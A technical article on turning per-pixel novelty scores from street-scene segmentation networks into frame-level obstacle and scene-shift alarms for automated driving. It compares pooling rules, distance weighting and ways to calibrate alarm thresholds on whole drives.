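The background is easy to define when a network separates a lung nodule from the tissue around it. A street network has separate classes for road, building, vegetation and sky, so the designer has to decide which to leave out as background. The next table leaves out all four. Its invented frame contains 195,000 car pixels and 3,400 bicycle pixels, and all familiar pixels score 1. An obstacle of 1,600 pixels scores 6, and the result depends on the class the network gives it. The balanced average counts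 only the classes present in the frame.

| Network's label for the obstacle | Balanced class average | Area-weighted class average | Top share matched to foreground |
|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacle in the frame | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Train (no other train pixels) | 2.67 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Bicycle | 1.80 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Car | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Road | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.04 |

The balanced average works best when the network assigns the obstacle to a rare class. Bicycles make up less than 2% of the familiar foreground but provide half of the frame score. More cars do not reduce a rare class's weight, because all cars together count as one class, but more classes do. With seven familiar foreground classes in the frame, the obstacle labelled as a train would raise the average to only 1.63.

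The same property makes the balanced average vulnerable to small classification errors. If the network mistakes 20 pixels on the edge of a car for a train and they score 6, the frame in the table scores 2.67, the same as with a real obstacle. Ignoring classes with fewer than, say, 500 pixels would prevent this false alarm, but it would also exclude the obstacle at twice the distance, where it covers 400 pixels.

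Area weighting avoids such false alarms because a rare class has almost no influence. But it also gives little weight to small objects, where the errors often are, and Guarino and colleagues attribute its poor results in finding bad segmentations to this.

The matched top share depends strongly on traffic. If the network labels an obstacle on an empty road as some kind of object, the obstacle is the entire foreground, so the pool contains exactly its 1,600 pixels and the frame gets the full score of 6. The crowded street from the earlier example has 40 familiar objects of 2,500 pixels each and 24,000 outline pixels that score 4. It scores 1.72 without the obstacle and 1.79 with it. If the network labels the obstacle on the empty road as road, the pool is empty, so the rule needs a minimum pool size.

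### When the network labels the obstacle as road

*Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* (Di Biase, Blum and colleagues, 2021) describes three ways a segmentation network may label an unknown object. It may give the whole object one wrong class, such as labeling a bird as a person. It may split the object into several classes, such as labeling parts of a dog as person, vegetation and terrain. Or it may give the object the same class as its surroundings, such as labeling boxes on a street as street.

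The third outcome is the worst for class averages. If road counts as background, the average excludes the boxes' scores. Including road helps little. If the frame in the table also has 800,000 familiar road pixels, the obstacle raises the average of the road class from 1 to 1.01 and the balanced average over road, car and bicycle to 1.003. The average can also exclude some of a split object's scores, since vegetation and terrain are likely to count as background too.

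The pixel scores themselves may also be low, and no pooling rule can recover evidence that they do not contain. Di Biase and colleagues point out that the network is overconfident when it gives an object one wrong class or merges the object with the road, so the entropy of its class probabilities is low there.

Their method therefore uses an image comparison as well as confidence. A second network generates a street image from the predicted labels, and a third compares it with the camera image. Where the first network labelled a box as road, the generated image shows plain road, so the two images differ. The comparison works less well where the labels are a noisy mixture, but uncertainty is usually high there, so Di Biase's group combines both signals. Pooling still has to include the road, and the patch maximum suits this because it does not average the box with the rest of the surface.

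### Scoring regions before pooling them

A designer can group pixels into regions, give each region one score and pool the region scores, which avoids pooling over either huge classes or single pixels. Suppose each of the 40 familiar objects in the crowded street forms a region with 600 outline pixels that score 4 and 1,900 other pixels that score 1. Each region's mean score is then 1.72. An obstacle region scores 6, whether it covers 1,600 pixels or 400, so the maximum over regions clearly separates a frame with the obstacle from the crowded street without it. As with boxes, a frame with more regions needs a stricter threshold. The main difficulty is forming a region around an object that the network does not know.

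Udayangani and colleagues divide the image into superpixels, small groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. Each contains about 200 pixels, so a Cityscapes frame has roughly 10,000 of them. Averaging an existing novelty score within each superpixel, with no other change, had different effects on different test sets. The table gives the share of familiar pixels flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of the novel pixels.

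| Test set | Single pixels | Superpixels |
|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Static (pasted-in objects) | 17.8% | 15.8% |
| RoadAnomaly (real unusual objects) | 70.2% | 68.1% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacles (small, on the road) | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found (small, on the road) | 41.8% | 45.2% |

The false-alarm rate fell by about 2 points on the first two sets but rose on both sets of small road obstacles, probably because a superpixel can contain both an obstacle and the road around it. If an obstacle of 100 pixels scoring 6 shares a superpixel with 100 road pixels scoring 1, all 200 pixels get the average score of 3.5. These rates count pixels, so they do not show how many obstacles the method missed.

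*Neural Network Meta Classifier* (Runtas and Petković, 2024) forms regions from the novelty scores by joining neighbouring pixels whose normalised entropy is at least 0.7. It computes 75 measures for each region, including its uncertainty, size, shape and position. A second classifier uses these measures to predict whether the region overlaps a real novel object, and the method deletes regions that are predicted not to.

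Earlier work used logistic regression to tell real regions from false ones. Runtas and Petković replaced it with a small neural network and tested both on regions from the Lost and Found test images. The AUROC rose from 93.4% to 96.8%, and the improvement was clearest for regions of very few pixels. If the classifier's outputs for real and false regions followed normal distributions with equal spread, a filter that keeps 95% of the real regions would also keep about 31% of the false ones with logistic regression and 16% with the neural network.

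The filter also cannot restore an object whose pixels all fall below the entropy threshold, because such an object never becomes a region. The classifier needs labelled examples of novel objects to train on, so it could do worse on unfamiliar kinds of debris than on Lost and Found, which reuses a few pieces of cargo in many images.

Joining neighbouring pixels can merge two objects that touch in the image. *UGainS* (Nekrasov, Hermans and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the Segment Anything Model, a general segmentation network that outlines the object at a given point. UGainS chooses 50 points among the pixels with high novelty scores, each as far as possible from the points already chosen, and the model draws a mask for each one. UGainS then scores each mask by the mean novelty score inside it and removes duplicate masks.

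On the 100 validation images of Fishyscapes Lost & Found, at least one point fell on 72% of the 188 novel objects. Randomly chosen points reached only 60%, because they land more often on large objects. When Nekrasov's group raised the number of points from 20 to 300, the average precision for whole objects, which rewards correct masks and penalises false ones, fell from 30.8% to 24.4%.

With the mask scores alone, the threshold that caught 95% of the novel pixels also flagged 99.5% of the familiar ones, presumably because some novel pixels had no mask and so scored no higher than the rest of the image. Adding the mask scores to the original pixel scores reduced that share to 6.6%, slightly below the 7.5% for the pixel scores alone. A frame alarm should keep a pixel-based rule alongside the region scores, so that an object without a region can still trigger it.

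A method can miss most of the objects in the same images and still score well on an area-based measure. Nekrasov and colleagues calculated that a method that finds only the 25 largest of the 188 objects would reach an average precision of 69% at the pixel level but only 14% for whole objects.

### Correcting for distance

Small objects are often just far away, and the geometry of the camera shows by how much. Lis, Honari and colleagues (2022), in *Perspective Aware Road Obstacle Detection*, compute a perspective map, which gives the width in pixels of an object one metre wide at each point on the road. For a camera with focal length $f$ in pixels, height $H$ in metres above a flat road and pitch angle $\theta$, the width at row $v$ is

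$$P(v)=\frac{\cos\theta}{H}\,\bigl(f\tan\theta-v\bigr)$$

Rows are numbered upwards from the centre of the image, and the bracketed term is the number of pixels between the row and the horizon. For a level camera 1.5 metres above the road, the formula gives the same widths as the earlier rule for window sizes, such as 40 pixels at a point 60 pixels below the horizon.

Lis and colleagues feed the map into an obstacle-detection network instead of using it to weight scores. They also use it when pasting artificial obstacles into the training images, so that distant obstacles are small. The network can then learn that a patch 20 pixels wide may be a real obstacle far ahead but only a few leaves close to the car.

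With both changes, the F1 score was 67.1% on RoadObstacle21, a test set of 327 images with obstacles on roads. This score counts whole obstacles and false regions. Removing the map from the network lowered it to 52.5%, pasting in objects of arbitrary size lowered it to 56.1%, and doing both lowered it to 43.7%. The two changes reduced false alarms mostly close to the car and slightly increased the number of obstacles found.

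Two of these versions swapped order on a pixel-based measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, where the version with pasted objects of arbitrary size scored 77.1% and the full method scored 75.2%. Lis and colleagues explain that the networks trained on arbitrary sizes often covered large obstacles more completely but missed small ones.

A designer could use the map in pooling by dividing an obstacle's pixel count by the value of $P^2$ where the obstacle meets the road, which gives its approximate area in square metres. An obstacle one metre wide and one metre high counts as 1,600/40² = 1 at 50 metres and as 400/20² = 1 at 100 metres. Summing novelty scores with these weights would remove the effect of distance, but it would also magnify errors near the horizon. A pixel five rows below the horizon would have as much weight as 144 pixels at 50 metres.

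The correction also depends on the pitch angle, which changes when the car brakes. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, an error of half a degree moves the horizon by 17 pixels. The obstacle at 100 metres would then appear to cover either 0.4 or 5.7 square metres, depending on the direction of the error. At 25 metres, the range is only 0.8 to 1.4 square metres. Lis and colleagues suggest updating the angle during the drive.

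### Giving nearby objects more weight

Bolte, Bär and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving*, take the opposite approach and give more weight to objects near the vehicle. They define a corner case as a relevant object in a relevant location that the system cannot predict. A network predicts each video frame from the frames before it, and the squared difference between predicted and actual pixels, $e_i^2$, serves as the local score. Their frame score is

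$$\epsilon'=\sum_{i\in M} e_i^2\left(1-\frac{h_i}{H_{\text{img}}-1}\right)$$

where $M$ contains the pixels that a segmentation network assigns to people, riders or vehicles, $h_i$ is the pixel's row counted from the bottom, and $H_{\text{img}}$ is the number of rows. The weight falls from 1 in the bottom row to 0 in the top row, as a simple substitute for measured distance.

The next table applies the formula to a one-square-metre obstacle with $e_i^2=1$ at every pixel. It assumes that the horizon is halfway up a 1,024-row image and that the network labels the obstacle as a vehicle.

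| Distance | Pixels | Average weight | Contribution to the frame score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 40,000 | 0.70 | 27,800 |
| 50 m | 1,600 | 0.54 | 862 |
| 100 m | 400 | 0.52 | 208 |

The obstacle contributes 134 times as much at 10 metres as at 100. Its larger area in the image accounts for a factor of 100, and the row weights for only 1.3. Summing over pixels already gives near objects much more influence, so the row weights add little.

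If the network labels the obstacle as road, the obstacle adds nothing to the score at any distance, because road is not in $M$. Bolte and colleagues expect a separate detector to handle unknown objects in a future system.

They finally rescale the score so that the lowest value in a set of frames becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. For use in a moving vehicle, they suggest taking the lowest and highest values from either the frames seen so far or a validation set. With the frames seen so far, every new highest score becomes 1 and triggers the alarm at any threshold, even on a drive where nothing unusual appears. Fixed limits from validation data avoid this.

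Bolte and colleagues had no labelled corner cases, so they could not measure detection or false-alarm rates. In a demonstration video from Stuttgart, the score was highest when a pedestrian suddenly crossed the street at a bend, which is at least plausible.

Whether a distant object matters depends on the vehicle's speed. With a reaction time of one second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, a vehicle needs 18 metres to stop from 10 metres per second and 105 metres from 30 metres per second. An obstacle 100 metres ahead is therefore already too close for the faster vehicle, though harmless for now to the slower one. Weights based on time to collision would reflect this better than weights based on image rows. Bolte and colleagues mention laser measurements as a basis for calculating that time.

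### Weighting by the driving path

An object's position relative to the road also matters. *CODA* (2022), a dataset of unusual objects in street scenes, includes an object only if it blocks or is about to block a potential path of the vehicle, so trees and buildings beside the road are excluded. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* uses the definition of a corner case from Bolte's group, which also requires a relevant location.

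A designer can apply this to a frame alarm by dividing the permitted false alarms unevenly between objects. Suppose 5 of 40 boxes lie in the vehicle's path, and the alarm may flag 1% of familiar frames. The designer gives 0.8% to the 5 boxes in the path, or 0.16% each, and 0.2% to the other 35, or about 0.0057% each. The rates for all 40 boxes add up to 1%, so the limit holds even if the boxes depend on each other, as long as the weights do not depend on the novelty scores.

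With the same normal scores as before, a novel object whose score is shifted by 3.5 triggers the alarm about 71% of the time if it is in the path and 36% if it is outside. With equal rates, both figures would be 51%. Ignoring everything outside the path would raise the detection rate inside it only to about 73%, and the alarm would miss an animal at the roadside until it stepped into the path. An animal running at 5 metres per second covers 15 metres in three seconds, so a corridor only as wide as the vehicle is too narrow for objects that can move.

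## Comparing pooling rules and combining them

Finding which pooling rule best separates familiar from novel images requires real score maps, because calculations on invented frames show only how a rule behaves. Guarino and colleagues tested the mean, top-k, patch, threshold and class rules on ten pairs of image sets. In each pair, one set resembles the network's training images and the other differs from them in a known way. Four pairs use stained tissue, two use lung scans, two use microscope images of worms and other small organisms, one uses crops and weeds, and one uses street scenes.

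They computed the pixel scores by Monte Carlo dropout, running the network ten times with a random selection of its units switched off each time. A pixel's score is the entropy of its averaged class probabilities, scaled between 0 and 1. To rank the rules, they drew 500 bootstrap samples (random redraws of the same images, with repeats) from each test set and calculated the AUROC for every sample. They averaged these values within each test and then across the ten tests.

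In six of the ten tests, the mean over all pixels did little better than guessing. The balanced and area-weighted class averages ranked highest, along with GMM-All, which combines several pooling rules. The above-threshold average ranked last. The order was similar when the pixel scores came from ensembles of networks. With scores based only on a network's highest class probability, the mean over all pixels rose from 12th place to 7th.

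Guarino and colleagues attribute the success of class averages to proportion invariance, meaning that the amount of background does not affect them. This helps in a lung scan or a microscope image, where a few objects lie in a large, uninformative area. Street frames have no comparable background, and class averages can miss an obstacle that has been labelled as road. The high ranking of class averages is therefore weak evidence for using them to find obstacles.

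The mean separated malignant lung nodules from benign ones well, but size may partly explain this result, because malignant nodules are usually larger. Using scans from the same collection, Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024) found in *ValUES* that summed uncertainty grows with nodule size and that dividing by the size removes the relationship. On a street, a familiar truck close to the camera could raise the mean in the same way.

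The ranking is less certain than the reported p-values imply. Ten datasets give ten pairs of results for any two rules, and the smallest one-sided p-value the test can produce from ten pairs is 1/1,024, or about 0.001. Guarino and colleagues report far smaller values, so they must have counted bootstrap samples as separate pairs. Drawing more samples from the same images lowers the p-value without adding evidence about new datasets. Some test sets are also small. With 25 familiar and 50 novel images, as in two of the tissue tests, the AUROC of a rule that guessed at random would vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 7 points.

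### Game streets against real streets

For the street test, Guarino and colleagues took their network trained on frames from the video game GTA V and compared 300 other GTA V frames with 300 from Cityscapes. Both sets contain the same 19 classes, and every Cityscapes frame counts as novel, so this tests scene-wide shift. The mean did well, as expected from the earlier fog calculation.

The best separation came from a score for the spatial structure of the uncertainty. For each pixel $i$ with score $u_i$, this method looks at a window of 3 by 3 pixels and computes the share $w_i$ of pixels in it where the score changes steeply. The frame score is

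$$\frac{\sum_i u_i w_i}{\sum_i u_i}$$

which is 1 if all the uncertainty lies along sharp edges in the score map and 0 if it all lies in flat areas. Two related scores replace $w_i$ with a measure of how strongly similar values cluster together, or of how much the values in the window vary.

The network's uncertainty was more diffuse on Cityscapes frames, so they had lower edge scores than the game frames. An alarm that triggers only on high scores would have missed the shift, even though the edge score separated the two sets better than any other score.

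A small obstacle would hardly change the edge score. In the earlier crowded street, the 1,600 obstacle pixels hold 0.44% of the total uncertainty, so they can move the score by less than half a percentage point, whatever their shape. The test therefore provides no evidence about finding a single obstacle. Game images and camera images also differ throughout the frame, which may make them easier to tell apart than images from two real cities.

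The result may not apply to Mahalanobis distances either, because they have no upper limit. All the pixel scores in the benchmark lie between 0 and 1, so one pixel can add only a limited amount to an average. Guarino and colleagues warn that extreme pixels can dominate the pooled result when scores are unbounded, and that such scores may need different pooling rules.

Kahl and colleagues earlier used the same two street datasets to compare the sum over the frame with the highest patch score. They reduced the frames to a quarter of their width and height, so their 10-by-10-pixel patches correspond to about 40 by 40 pixels at full size. The table gives the AUROC for three pixel scores from an ensemble of five networks, averaged over three training runs.

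| Pixel score | Sum over the frame | Highest patch |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 72% | 33% |
| Average entropy of the five predictions | 67% | 29% |
| Mutual information | 90% | 91% |

The entropy of the averaged prediction equals the sum of the other two scores, average entropy and mutual information. Average entropy measures how uncertain the networks are individually, and mutual information measures how much they disagree.

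With either entropy score, the highest patch usually came from a familiar frame, probably because Kahl and colleagues randomly replaced the labels of five classes, including road and car, with a duplicate class a third of the time. This trained the networks to make uncertain predictions over large areas of familiar streets. All five networks learned the same uncertainty, so it adds little to their disagreement. With mutual information, which measures this disagreement, the highest patch worked as well as the sum.

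A designer who tested only entropy would have rejected the patch maximum, although the problem was the pixel score. Real streets also have areas where a network's predictions are always uncertain, such as the border between road and pavement. A designer who bases the alarm on the maximum has to remove this routine uncertainty first, for instance by standardising scores within each class.

On the lung scans, the ranking of the pooling rules depended on the kind of novelty. With mutual information from the ensemble, the above-threshold average detected nodules of unfamiliar texture with an AUROC of 72%, compared with 65% for the highest-scoring patch. For malignant nodules, the patch did better, with 89% compared with 75% for the above-threshold average. Kahl and colleagues recommend testing several pooling rules on each task, since this requires no retraining.

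The two benchmarks support each other less than independent benchmarks would, because they share researchers and Guarino's group took its street and lung experiments from Kahl's.

### Predicting failed segmentations

A pooled score can also predict which images the network has segmented badly. To measure how well it does this, Guarino and colleagues accepted images in order of increasing pooled score and tracked the average error of those accepted. The error is one minus the Dice score, which is twice the overlap of the predicted and true areas divided by the sum of the two areas. A good pooling rule keeps the average error low until only the worst images are left to accept.

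The top share matched to the foreground performed best, followed by the balanced class average and the combined scores. The mean ranked last overall, although it did well on the street frames, where most of the badly segmented images were novel. The above-threshold average, which had been worst at detecting novelty, did well in tests where the errors lay along object outlines.

In driving scenes, those outlines can fill a top-k pool and hide an obstacle, but they are also where a network makes many of its segmentation errors. A rule that predicts poor segmentation well may therefore work badly as an obstacle alarm.

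Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, studied failure prediction on six datasets of brain, heart, prostate, lung and kidney scans, three of which have test images from unfamiliar scanners or hospitals. The mean was usually among the worst rules here too. Leaving out a 4-pixel-wide band along predicted boundaries improved results slightly, as did using the least confident patch, but neither was better on every dataset.

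Zenk and colleagues also tried learning the pooling rule from examples. They trained a regression forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict the Dice score from five simple features: the mean confidence in the foreground, in the background and along boundaries, the size of the foreground, and its number of separate parts. This helped on most datasets but failed badly on the prostate scans, perhaps because only 26 cases were available for training and validation.

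The most reliable method averages the Dice scores between all ten pairs of segmentations from an ensemble of five networks, without pooling pixel scores. On the kidney and lung scans, it lowered the average error of accepted images by more than 0.1 compared with averaging a single network's pixel scores. Part of that gain comes from the ensemble's better segmentations. The method can miss a failure when all five networks make the same mistake, as happened with one kidney scan.

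Measuring agreement between segmentations is a poor way to detect a small obstacle. Suppose two networks agree on 195,000 car pixels, but only one also labels the 1,600 obstacle pixels as car. Their Dice score for cars is still 0.996.

Zenk and colleagues also tested a Mahalanobis distance, which ranked first on most datasets at detecting novel scans but was not among the best at predicting failures. A scan from a new hospital is novel even if the network segments it perfectly. Similarly, an alarm that is good at detecting a new city may stop the vehicle on streets that its perception system handles well. The Mahalanobis method averages network features before measuring the distance, so the result does not show how to pool per-pixel distances.

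### Fitting a mixture model to pooled scores

No rule led in every test, so Guarino and colleagues combined them in GMM-All. It first computes 16 pooled scores $f_1(U),\dots,f_{16}(U)$ for each score map $U$, of which 13 measure the level of uncertainty and three its spatial structure. It then standardises each score and fits a Gaussian mixture model, a sum of several multidimensional bell curves, to the values from familiar images that are not in the test set. A statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters sets the number of curves. The final score is

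$$-\ln p\bigl(f_1(U),\dots,f_{16}(U)\bigr)$$

where $p$ is the fitted density. A frame scores high if its combination of pooled scores is rare among familiar frames.

Modelling the mean and maximum together can reveal unusual combinations of the two. Suppose they follow a two-dimensional bell curve over familiar frames, with a correlation of 0.8. A frame in which both lie 1.5 standard deviations above average is ordinary, since 29% of familiar frames are at least as unusual. If the maximum is 1.5 standard deviations above average and the mean 1.5 below, only about one familiar frame in 77,000 is at least as unusual. A small obstacle on a quiet road could produce this combination, because its score would be a normal maximum in heavy traffic but unusual in a frame with so little uncertainty elsewhere.

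The density also reacts to unusually low scores. In the same example, a frame with both scores 3 standard deviations below average sets off an alarm set to a 1% false-alarm rate. This could cause needless alarms on an empty, well-lit road, but it could also detect the Indian streets that got lower mean uncertainty than Cityscapes in the earlier weather and location test.

In six of the ten novelty detection tests, GMM-All matched or beat every model fitted to a single pooled score. Leaving out one score usually made little difference. On the street frames, the edge score accounted for almost all of GMM-All's success and separated the two sets by itself.

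GMM-All performed poorly on two tests that use the same real tissue images for different segmentation tasks. Several single scores, including the mean, did separate familiar from novel images on these tests. Guarino and colleagues point to tissue folds, background noise and varying cell positions, which made the scores vary so widely in both familiar and novel images that there was no clear gap between them. Familiar driving frames also vary, from tunnels to crowded crossings, and could cause the same problem.

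Fitting the model also requires many familiar images. One bell curve over 16 scores has 152 parameters if every pair of scores can be correlated, but the dataset of familiar worm images has only 100. A vehicle fleet can record far more images.

If an alarm has more than one level of response, its score should also rise with the severity of the change. Guarino and colleagues tested this by altering synthetic tissue images step by step. GMM-All rose in 94% of comparisons when they weakened the staining of cell nuclei, and in 84% when they added blood cells. The mean rose almost every time but separated altered from unaltered images less clearly than GMM-All did.

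### Adding structure to the maximum

In factory inspection, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *StructCore*, keep the maximum and add a correction for the rest of the score map. The correction uses three numbers: the standard deviation of the scores, the mean of the top 1%, and the roughness of the map, which is the total difference between neighbouring pixels divided by the number of pixels. With these as $\phi_1,\phi_2,\phi_3$, the image score is

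$$S=\max_i u_i+\lambda\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{3}\left(\frac{\phi_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right)^2}$$

where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of $\phi_j$ over defect-free training images. The weight $\lambda$ gives both terms the same spread on those images, so the method needs no examples of defects.

The correction raised the average AUROC from 98.7% to 99.6% on MVTec AD and from 97.6% to 98.4% on VisA. On MVTec AD, using only the standard deviation or only the top-1% mean raised it by almost 0.9 points, and using both with roughness raised it by 1.0. Including roughness with the other two improved the AUROC by only 0.02 points. With PatchCore's usual network, the correction raised the AUROC by only 0.3 points.

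Gains for individual products are less certain. Results for pills improved most, from 93.7% to 99.1%, but another table in the paper gives 98.1% for the plain maximum. With a memory bank ten times as large, the maximum reached 99.4% without the correction and 99.2% with it, so better patch scores can make the correction unnecessary.

The maximum remains important for small defects. On one of VisA's two macaroni products, the correction term alone had an AUROC of 90.4%, compared with 94.3% for the maximum and 94.2% for the combination. With the larger memory bank, the correction term had 86.4%, the maximum 94.7% and the combination 93.1%, so adding the correction made the result worse.

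The correction would also cause problems for a street alarm because it treats deviations in both directions alike. If all three numbers lie two standard deviations below average, as they might on an empty road, the square root is 3.5, the same as if they all lay two above. Ordinary streets vary much more in appearance than defect-free products of one kind. Counting only positive deviations would prevent alarms caused by low values, but it would miss shifts that make the score map smoother.

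### Two alarms with one false-alarm budget

A simpler design runs one alarm on the maximum and another on the mean, and warns if either goes off. If each flags 0.5% of familiar frames, the two together flag at most 1%, however strongly they depend on each other. The same design can combine the results of separate branches for unknown objects and for the scene.

The next table returns to frames with 40 independent, normally distributed box scores.

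| Alarm at no more than 1% false alarms per frame | One object shifted by 3.5 | All 40 shifted by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum only | 51% | 6% |
| Mean only | 4% | 80% |
| Maximum at 0.5%, mean at 0.5% | 45% | 73% |
| Maximum at 0.8%, mean at 0.2% | 49% | 63% |

When the two rules split the permitted false-alarm rate equally, the pair's detection rate is 6 or 7 percentage points below that of the better single rule in each case, but the pair avoids the near-total failure of the other rule. It also detects far more than top-5 pooling, which catches about 20% in both cases. The loss is small because halving the permitted false-alarm rate raises the threshold for the maximum only from 3.48 to 3.66.

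Dependence between boxes again weakens the mean far more than the maximum. If every pair of boxes has a correlation of 0.1, an alarm on the mean at 0.5% catches only about 13% of frames in which all scores shift by 0.5. A designer could then give the maximum most of the budget or replace the mean with a score computed from the whole image.

For pixel maps, the patch maximum can replace the box maximum. Each alarm needs only one threshold, set from familiar frames, whereas GMM-All must model 16 scores together. The pair of alarms cannot detect an unusual combination of a fairly high maximum and a low mean, since neither score is extreme by itself. However, the pair shows which kind of novelty caused the warning, so the vehicle could brake for a high maximum and prepare to hand over to a driver for a high mean.

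## Setting the alarm threshold and testing the alarm

A designer can set the threshold on a pooled frame score without any examples of novel objects, because familiar drives alone determine the false-alarm rate. The designer can then use frames with novel objects to measure how much the alarm detects at that threshold.

### Setting the threshold on whole drives

The procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside whole familiar drives that played no part in training the network, fitting the novelty score or choosing the pooling rule.
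2. Compute the pooled score of every frame in about half of these drives.
3. Place the threshold at the quantile that matches the permitted false-alarm rate. For a rate of 1%, 99% of the frames score below it.
4. Leave the threshold unchanged and count the false alarms on the remaining drives.

Splitting the data by frame instead of by drive would make the last step unreliable. Neighbouring frames show almost the same scene, so nearly every test frame would have a close copy among the calibration frames. The measured rate would then match the chosen one even if the alarm went off constantly in a new place. For this kind of check, Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016) recorded the training and test drives in completely different surroundings for *Lost and Found*, a dataset of small obstacles on German roads.

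In *PixOOD*, Vojíř, Šochman and Matas (2025) also start from familiar data. They limit the share of familiar pixels that their method wrongly rejects, and look for the decision rule that accepts the fewest novel pixels within that limit. The limit applies to pixels, so a frame alarm still needs its own quantile, taken after pooling.

Benchmarks often set thresholds in ways a vehicle cannot. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) uses the threshold with the best pixel-level F1 score, and finding it requires labels for the novel pixels. At that threshold, the best method in the paper's obstacle test missed 136 of 388 obstacles and produced 151 false regions in 327 images. At 10 frames per second, that rate would produce more than four false regions every second.

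### Flagged frames and alarm episodes

At 10 frames a second, an hour of driving has 36,000 frames. With a frame-level false-alarm rate of 1%, the alarm flags 360 of them, and with a rate of 0.1%, it flags 36.

These frames rarely come one at a time. If an odd advertising sign sets off the alarm, it will probably keep doing so until the car has passed it. A test should therefore also count episodes, for example by treating flagged frames less than a second apart as one episode. If an episode contains 20 flagged frames on average, a rate of 1% means 18 episodes an hour and a rate of 0.1% means 1.8. Passengers care most about the number of episodes, because they notice each time the car brakes.

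As with boxes, a threshold set by ranking reference scores needs at least 999 reference frames to support a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. With only 999, the threshold is the highest score, so the true rate depends heavily on that one frame. The next table assumes independent frames.

| Calibration frames | Threshold | Average false-alarm rate | Standard deviation between calibration sets |
|---|---|---|---|
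| 999 | highest score | 0.1% | 0.10 points |
| 9,999 | 10th highest | 0.1% | 0.03 points |
| 99,999 | 100th highest | 0.1% | 0.01 points |

With 999 frames, there is a 14% chance that the actual false-alarm rate is more than twice the intended one. To be 95% sure that the actual rate is at most 0.1%, a designer needs to set the threshold at the highest score from 2,995 independent frames.

The 2,995 frames a camera records in five minutes are far from independent. If episodes again last 20 frames, the 100 highest-scoring frames in the last row come from about five episodes, and a count of five varies by about 45%. Collecting 100 episodes at a rate of 0.1% would take two million frames, or 56 hours of driving.

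Ranking drives instead of frames avoids any assumption about neighbouring frames. The designer takes the highest frame score from each of $k$ familiar drives and sets the threshold to the highest of these scores. If a new drive is exchangeable with the others, it has at most a $1/(k+1)$ chance of setting off the alarm. With 99 one-hour drives, a new one-hour drive would have at most a 1% chance of containing a false alarm.

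Public datasets are much too small for this. *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) provides 10 familiar drives outside the training set, with 2,384 frames in total at 10 a second, so each drive lasts about 24 seconds on average. With 10 drives, the drive-level limit is 1/11, or 9%, for each new 24-second stretch. An hour has about 150 such stretches, so even the strictest threshold from these drives can only guarantee that, on average, no more than about 14 of them contain a false alarm.

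### Requiring several flagged frames

An alarm can wait until, say, three of the last five frames exceed the threshold. If frames were independent and 1% of familiar ones exceeded it, this would happen in only 0.001% of frames, or about once in three hours.

In practice, false alarms last longer than that calculation assumes. Suppose the 360 flagged frames in an hour consist of 60 isolated frames and 15 episodes of 20 frames each. The three-of-five rule removes the isolated frames but keeps all 15 episodes, so the number of alarms falls from 75 to 15. The rule works well against flickering reflections, but not against a strange sign that stays in view for two seconds.

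Waiting for a third flagged frame also delays the alarm until at least 0.2 seconds after the first, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels 6 metres. If each frame has a 60% chance of exceeding the threshold, the delay averages a third of a second, and the car travels 10 metres.

The rule misses small, distant objects most often. If an object has a 60% chance of exceeding the threshold in each frame, it does so in at least three of five independent frames 68% of the time. At 30% per frame, this falls to 16%. The alarm therefore often sounds only once the object is closer and its score has risen.

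Requiring three of five frames to exceed the threshold reduces false alarms, so a designer can lower the threshold and accept some of them back. If the frame scores for familiar scenes are normal and independent, a threshold that 4.75% of single frames exceed meets the three-of-five condition 0.1% of the time. A novel object that raises the frame score by 2.5 standard deviations then meets the condition within five frames 94% of the time, compared with 80% for a single-frame alarm with a 0.1% false alarm rate. Dependence between frames reduces this advantage, so the designer should calibrate the complete rule on whole drives instead of relying on this calculation.

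The novelty should also be in the same place in each flagged frame. Otherwise, a reflection on the left in one frame, a sign on the right in another and a shadow ahead in a third could together trigger the alarm. Lee and colleagues suggest collecting evidence across video frames as a next step for their box test.

### One threshold or several

A maximum rule with one threshold gives more false alarms in crowded frames, and the Šidák correction evens out the false-alarm rate across frames. The next table shows the effect at a stricter false-alarm rate of 0.1% of all frames, with equal driving time at 5, 20 and 40 boxes per frame. Scores are again independent and normal, and the novel object's score is shifted by 3.5.

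| Boxes in frame | One threshold: false flags per hour | One threshold: object detected | Threshold by count: false flags per hour | Threshold by count: object detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 34% | 36 | 48% |
| 20 | 33 | 34% | 36 | 35% |
| 40 | 66 | 34% | 36 | 29% |

Count-dependent thresholds move false alarms from crowded streets to quiet roads, where the alarm also becomes more sensitive. This suits an alarm that triggers braking, but the alarm detects fewer unexpected objects on crowded streets, where such an object may be a toy with a child nearby.

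At a rate of 0.1%, the correction needs 39,999 reference boxes in each stratum for frames with 40 boxes, about ten times as many as at 1%. Ranking the pooled score among familiar frames with a similar number of boxes avoids this, but each group then needs at least 999 frames of its own. If frames with over 40 boxes make up 2% of driving, the designer must record about 50,000 frames to get 999 of them.

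Separate thresholds for different scene types run short of data even sooner. Of the 2,384 familiar frames in the DriveOSS validation drives, 79 show night scenes, all from one drive. A threshold based on the ranks of those 79 frames' scores cannot support a false-alarm rate below 1.25%, and one drive cannot represent all night driving.

Separate thresholds can also hide novelty that the alarm should report. If foggy frames get a higher threshold, the alarm stops responding to fog. In the two-alarm design, the threshold for the maximum could depend on the weather while the threshold for the mean stays the same in all weather, so the alarm on the mean still reports fog.

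Vojíř and colleagues compare similar choices for pixels. Calibrating each class separately gives every class the chosen error rate and works best when only one class, such as road, matters. When every class counts, calibrating them all together works better, partly because separate calibration produces extra false alarms when the network misclassifies a pixel. Assigning a frame to the wrong scene type would also cause extra false alarms.

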